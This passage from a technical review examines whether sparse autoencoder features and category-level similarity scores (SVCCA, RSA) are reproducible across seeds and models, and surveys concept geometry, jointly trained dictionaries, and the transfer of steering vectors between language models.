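They also prove that two dictionaries become more similar with more data under certain conditions. One condition is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. Nobody has shown that language-model activations meet this condition. The plateau at 8% suggests that either they don't or training gets stuck before it reaches the best dictionary.

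### Which features recur

Features in a category table probably recur in retrained dictionaries more often than average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Unstable features also tend to respond to surface forms. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. A category, by contrast, is built from whole words, and its features were also matched between two separately trained SAEs.

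Lim and colleagues measured how crowded a feature is by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to recur in retrained dictionaries. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding alone can be used to pick out the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature is active. If the four "pain" features of Pythia-70M lie close together, they may be among the more reproducible ones.

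Some exceptions could change a category. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the SAE trained with the other seed responded to characters inside longer words, and the two features had an alignment of only 0.10. One SAE could therefore have a country feature that another SAE of the same model lacks.

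### A stable span with unstable directions

A semantic subspace is both a set of feature directions and the space they span. The span could stay the same even if the individual directions change. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different sets of directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the leading directions of the unstable features in one run closely approximated the unstable features of other runs, although hardly any single feature recurred. They then built an artificial dictionary in 32 dimensions, with 80 generic features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly under every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

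This result doesn't carry over directly to SVCCA, which measures something else. Take the decompositions from the SVCCA procedure, with $A$ and $B$ now holding the feature directions of two SAEs of one model. The two comparisons use different parts of them:

$$\text{SVCCA: singular values of } \tilde U_A^{\top}\tilde U_B, \qquad \text{span overlap: singular values of } \tilde V_A^{\top}\tilde V_B .$$

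Reordering the feature rows changes the columns of $\tilde U$ but not the columns of $\tilde V$, which are directions in the activation space. When two rows of the rectangle example are swapped, the features still span the same plane, but SVCCA falls to 0.5. A model's SAEs could therefore give low SVCCA scores for emotions even if the emotion span is perfectly reproducible.

Span overlap has an advantage over SVCCA for small categories because its mean square by chance is only about $k/d$, where $k$ is the number of components kept and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the model. For 24 emotion features in Pythia-70M, with all 23 components kept, that is 23/512, or about 0.04, whereas SVCCA would always give 1. However, span overlap works only when both SAEs describe the same activation space.

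The published evidence also concerns a much larger span than any single category has. The unstable features of GPT-2 together have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they use evenly) of about 450 to 500 out of 768. We can infer little from that about whether 24 emotion features would span the same subspace after retraining.

Lim and colleagues argued against a shared span as the explanation for their own result. In a crowded region, a feature might seem to recur only because an unrelated direction lies close by, but matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because the test covers features that have a close match, while the shared-span account is mainly about features that have none. The test is also encouraging for semantic subspace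 SVCCA, since it shows that matching features by activity and matching them by direction usually give the same partner within a model.

For months, the span may be more stable across seeds than the features are. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, selected 77 features of a Mistral-7B SAE that respond to month names, although the months lie on a ring. They prove a lower bound on the number of directions an SAE needs to approximate points in a plane when only one direction can be active at a time. Halving the permitted error doubles this bound. An SAE that has to spread many directions around a ring may well place them differently with different seeds, but the theorem doesn't address seeds.

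### How SVCCA can be high when few features recur

A full-space SVCCA score can stay high even if most directions fail the 0.7 threshold. Suppose that each direction in one SAE has cosine $c$ with its partner in the other and otherwise differs from it at random. With one retained component, a leading line that holds a share $s$ of the variance, $d$ dimensions and thousands of features, the expected score is about

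$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1-c^2}{c^2\,s\,d}}} .$$

For 512 dimensions and a leading line with 2% of the variance, the formula gives the following.

| Cosine between partners | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 |

The random differences are spread over 512 dimensions, so only a small part of them falls along the leading line. Two SAEs with cosines of 0.5 score 0.88, even though they share no features by the usual criterion. So the finding that only 30% or 42% of features recur is compatible with high SVCCA scores, and a high score is no evidence that individual directions are reproducible. A researcher who wants to transfer the steering vector for one emotion needs that direction to be reliable, which SVCCA doesn't measure.

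### What the variation between SAEs does to a category score

Suppose that a feature's position on the leading line has one part that comes from the model and another that comes from the particular SAE. If the SAE parts are random and independent, the score between two models is approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{models}}\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B} ,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores between two SAEs of the same model, for each of the two models. Psychologists use the same formula to correct correlations between unreliable tests.

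The correction to Gemma's score of 0.30 for nature depends heavily on same-model scores that are missing. If they were 0.94, as for TinyStories, the corrected similarity would be 0.32, and the models would arrange nature words differently. If they were 0.376, as for Pythia-70M, it would be 0.80. These same-model scores come from other models and from the full space, so neither corrected value is an estimate for Gemma. Until someone measures $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the category, a low score can't be attributed to the models.

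High scores are more informative than low ones, because independent variation between SAEs can only lower a score. The corrected similarity can't exceed 1, so the score of 0.83 for emotions in Pythia implies that $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$ is at least 0.83. On these assumptions, the published SAEs must be fairly reproducible along the leading emotion line, and much more reproducible than the short-trained SAEs were over the full space.

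The assumption of independence is weak because SAEs trained on similar text with similar settings could share the same distortions. How often "pain" occurs in the training text may affect how many features an SAE has for it, regardless of the language model. Both dictionaries would then contain a group of "pain" features, and the earlier example of repeated words showed that such groups alone can produce a high score. Retraining with a new seed wouldn't reveal this problem, because the groups would appear again.

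### A same-model baseline for categories

A baseline for single categories would separate the two sources of disagreement. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, it could work like this:

1. Train five SAEs on each model with the settings of the published ones and several billion tokens, changing both the seed and the order of the text.
2. Apply the same keyword lists, matching rule and filters to every pair of SAEs. This gives ten same-model comparisons for each model and 25 between the models.
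3. Same-model comparisons will probably keep more features, so draw equally large sets from all comparisons before computing SVCCA and RSA.
4. Repeat the comparison between models with SAEs trained on different text, and with SAEs of two randomised models.

The three seed studies kept the order of the text fixed. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match, so the order needs to change.

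If emotions scored 0.85 between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, a score of 0.83 between models would mean that changing the model matters hardly more than changing the seed. A score of 0.40 between models would mean that they differ. If the same-model score were only 0.40, the SAEs would be too unreliable to support a conclusion about the models. The last step would show whether a high score depends on shared text or appears even when nothing has been learned.

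Newer training methods could raise this baseline and make the comparison between models more precise. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction and reports better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse combination for each activation and reports more consistent dictionaries in vision and language models. More consistent dictionaries could still share a distortion, so the control with random models would still be necessary.

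Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Comparing two of these SAEs therefore can't show how much a new seed would change the directions, so researchers would have to train new ones. The shared seed may also have raised the scores that Lan and colleagues found between Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, because SAEs of the same size would have begun with identical directions.

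## Evidence from concept geometry, shared dictionaries and transfer between models

Besides computing a category score, researchers can test whether models share structure by looking for a recognisable shape in each model, training a single dictionary on several models, or transferring a direction from one model to another and checking whether it still works there.

### Months and weekdays on a circle

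The days of the week repeat, so we would expect a model that represents their order to place them around a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this pattern with SAEs. They grouped feature directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the rebuilt activations along pairs of principal components, the directions of greatest spread. The days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

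Seven items can go around a circle in 360 orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, and twelve items in about 20 million. Engels and colleagues examined up to four planes per group, so the days would appear in calendar order by chance about once in 90 tries, and the months almost never. A correlation score can't provide this kind of evidence, because two models that both placed the months on a straight line, or around a circle in the same scrambled order, would score just as high.

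A shared circle can get a low one-component score, as the stretched rectangle did. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle vary equally in every direction within their plane, so each model's leading line could point anywhere in it. If the models' lines differ by an angle $\theta$, the score is $|\cos\theta|$, which averages $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ over all angles and can be 0, while RSA is 1 at every angle.

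Models can share a shape but use it differently. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. GPT-2 answered 8, about as many as guessing would produce, although it also arranges the days of the week in a circle. In the two larger models, they moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with the one from a prompt about the other day.

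Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving a day along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. When they steered around the circle from an early layer, the output changed in seven steps. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, though in GPT-2 XL it was clearest for movements along the circle. Category scores are well suited to this structure because they compare only separate points.

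Most categories have no order that would produce a recognisable shape. Park and colleagues (2024) proposed that models represent a category as a polytope, a solid whose corners are the category's members. In the most regular case all corners are equally far apart, so there is no arrangement for two models to share. Emotions and countries presumably have more structure, but nobody can predict what shape they should form. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable shapes. Direct geometry therefore gives strong evidence for a few calendar categories and little for the others.

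### Dictionaries trained on several models

Bad matches between two separate SAEs can distort a category score, and joint training makes matching unnecessary. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on several vision models. It takes in an activation from any one of the models and has to rebuild the activations of the others as well. Let $x_b$ be the activation of model $b$, $h_a$ the sparse list that the encoder computes from model $a$, and $W_b$ the decoder for model $b$. In simplified form, training minimises

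$$\sum_a \sum_b \|x_b - W_b\,h_a\|_2^2 .$$

Each feature then has a direction in every model, given by its column in that model's decoder. The features range from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects.

Lindsey and colleagues described a related design, the crosscoder, in 2024. It computes one sparse list of feature values from the activations of both models and reconstructs both sets of activations from that list. If a feature belongs to only one model, its direction in the other has a length near zero. Comparing the two lengths therefore shows which individual features are shared, whereas a correlation score only summarizes the whole set.

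Joint training can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a feature of model A and a feature of model B are each active on 1% of tokens, and 80% of those tokens are the same. Two separate features produce 2 activations per 100 tokens, while a merged feature produces 1.2. If training limits the number of active features per token, merging them leaves room for other features, but it makes the reconstruction wrong in one of the models on 0.4% of tokens. The dictionary may then contain one "shared" feature where the models have two different ones. A crosscoder can reduce this bias by penalising each feature for the length of its directions in both models, because the penalty on a merged feature is then at least as large as the penalty on two separate ones.

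This pressure affects when features are active, but not their directions. Each model has its own decoder, and the objective does not reward placing joy near delight in both. A researcher could therefore take the columns for one category from two jointly trained decoders and compute SVCCA and RSA on them. The features would already be matched, and both dictionaries would come from the same training run. Repeated words could still raise the score, and features that exist in only one model would probably be missing.

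### Carrying directions between models

Lan and colleagues note that little research explains why steering methods transfer between models, though such transfers predate their paper. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a linear map between word embeddings to transfer a steering method from GPT-2 Large to other models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map on unembeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each candidate for the next token. Steering vectors transferred from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version had similar effects in most cases.

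Other experiments fit the map on activations. The researcher runs the same text through models A and B and looks for a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$x_B \approx M x_A + b .$$

A steering vector is usually a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector $\delta$ maps to $M\delta$. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) still adds the offset, which shifts every mapped vector by the same amount. Steering with the mapped vector shows whether the second model responds to it, which no similarity score can show.

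*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted such maps between two sizes of the same model family. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) worked across families, with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) restricted the map to a rotation and fitted it on vectors for individual words.

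| Study | Vectors carried | Map fitted on | Result in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | language of the reply, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | activations on general text | works well for some languages, poorly for others |
| Sadeghi and Becker | truthfulness and sentiment | 12,800 neutral texts | 44% to 93% of the effect of the model's own vector |
| Sadeghi and Becker | "unknown", which makes a model decline to answer | the same neutral texts | 30% to 79% of the effect of the model's own vector |
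| Murphy and Brostow | 300 words, 56 ordered pairs of language models | 6,000 other words | side effects correlate at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the model's own vector |
| Murphy and Brostow | object names, between language models and image classifiers | about 585 other class names | 20% to 23% of the effect of the model's own vector |

Success rate alone can be a poor measure of how much of a steering vector's effect is lost in transfer between models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Transferred vectors had a success rate of 71.0% and the models' own vectors 68.0%, a difference that is not significant. But a baseline already reached 65.7%, so there is little room for the success rate to differ between good and poor vectors.

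Chen and colleagues also transferred whole SAEs from a smaller model to a larger one. The transferred SAEs were worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, but for the Pythia models, starting training from a transferred SAE reduced the training computation by 30% to 50%. The researchers report that features for meaning transfer noticeably differently from features for text structure, which is a reason not to expect the same transfer rate for every category.

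Sadeghi and Becker found that directions for detecting a concept transfer between models more reliably than directions for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own detector. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than detectors did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. Part of the loss may also come from the maps between models, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. The gap between detection and steering matters for SVCCA because activation correlation matches features by what they detect, whereas a steering vector has to change the output.

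A rotation is a stricter test than an unrestricted linear map because it also preserves the distances that RSA compares. In Murphy and Brostow's experiment with language models, the rotation achieved 92% of the unrestricted map's result. The apparent conflict with the RSA scores of about 0.2 for full SAE spaces may arise because those scores compare different vectors. For each word, Murphy and Brostow use the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. This gives each word exactly one vector and requires no SAE or matching by activity.

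Some of this shared structure is present in word statistics. Murphy and Brostow also rotated vectors into Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text as input, to change the object it reported in a photo. Vectors from a language model, limited to 300 dimensions, succeeded in 74% of tests. Vectors from GloVe, a 300-dimensional set computed from how often words occur together, succeeded in 51%. Two language models could therefore share a good part of their arrangement just because both reflect which words appear near each other.

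Tests on the image classifiers, which were not trained on text, show that a broad group can transfer better than its members. A transferred vector raised the score of the intended class, but about two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than every closely related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. We would expect this pattern if two models separated the same broad groups but agreed less about the members of each.

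The experiment with language models doesn't test whether a map transfers to an unfamiliar category. Murphy and Brostow excluded fitting words that shared a stem with a test word, but the 6,000 fitting words could still include other words from the test word's category, such as "giraffe" when the test word was "elephant".

### Whether category scores predict transfer

A brief search found no study that tests whether high-scoring categories transfer better than low-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues use SVCCA to decide which layers to connect, but they compute it on all activations together. They also use only the highest-scoring layer, so their results can't show whether transfer would have been worse with a lower-scoring one.

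The closest study covers a single category, emotion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that read both images and text. Each emotion has one vector, averaged over many stories or images, so repeated words can't raise the score. When the models received the same stimuli, the median RSA between them was 0.95, about twice the 0.46 for emotions in Pythia, but each comparison used only 15 distances. The median CKA was 0.99, but the variance shares they report imply that randomly re-paired emotions would still average between about 0.6 and 0.9.

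Part of this agreement comes from the stimuli. Within a single model, the median RSA between vectors from different stimuli was only 0.66. With one collection of face photographs, disgust was closer to happiness in all three models. Comparing two models using different stimuli for each would be a stricter test of what the models themselves share.

Xing and colleagues then fitted a map from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL on ordinary photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. The cosine between a mapped emotion vector and Qwen3-VL's own rose from near 0 to 0.47 on average. A map fitted on neutral faces gave 0.70, which suggests that the choice of fitting data matters. The mapped vectors also steered Qwen3-VL. High similarity and successful transfer occur together for emotions in these models, but a single category can't show whether one predicts the other.

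Studies of other kinds of transfer suggest that a similarity score can predict one kind and not another. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) compared 272 ordered pairs of languages. The more two languages differed in syntax, the less accurate a probe trained on one was on the other (r = −0.66). Steering vectors also worked across languages, but their effect did not vary with syntactic distance. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) tested steering across robot tasks. The benefit of transfer correlated with overlap between activations from failed attempts (0.30 and 0.49 on two benchmarks), but not with overlap between activations from successful attempts.

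A high category score also need not lead to transfer for a geometrical reason. The score depends only on how the category's features lie relative to one another, while transfer also depends on how they lie relative to all other features. In the earlier example, model Y's four emotions are model X's rotated by 90 degrees, and the score is 1. Suppose that all other features in that plane have the same coordinates in both models. A map fitted on those features would leave every vector in the plane unchanged, so it would carry X's elation to (2, 1). Y's elation is at (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to that.

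The reverse inference is safer. If a rotation fitted outside the category maps every member in one model onto its counterpart in the other, the two models must arrange the members in the same way.

An experiment on whether scores predict transfer could work like this:

1. Choose at least 30 categories with the same number of words, and match one feature per word between the two models.
2. Compute RSA for each category, and SVCCA with several fixed numbers of components.
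3. For each category, fit a linear map and a rotation on matched features outside it, leaving out closely related words.
4. Carry the category's feature directions to the second model and steer with them. Measure how much each one raises the intended word relative to the other members, as a share of what the model's own direction achieves.
5. Correlate the category scores with these shares, controlling for word frequency and the quality of the matches.

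Comparing each word with other members of its category is essential, because otherwise a map would count as a success even if it preserved only that a word names an emotion, not which one. The researcher should also record the full-space score, to check whether adding the category score improves the prediction.

The experiment needs many categories. The SVCCA tables of Lan and colleagues have only six, and with that few a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant. About 30 categories would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Small categories have noisier scores, so using them would raise the number required.
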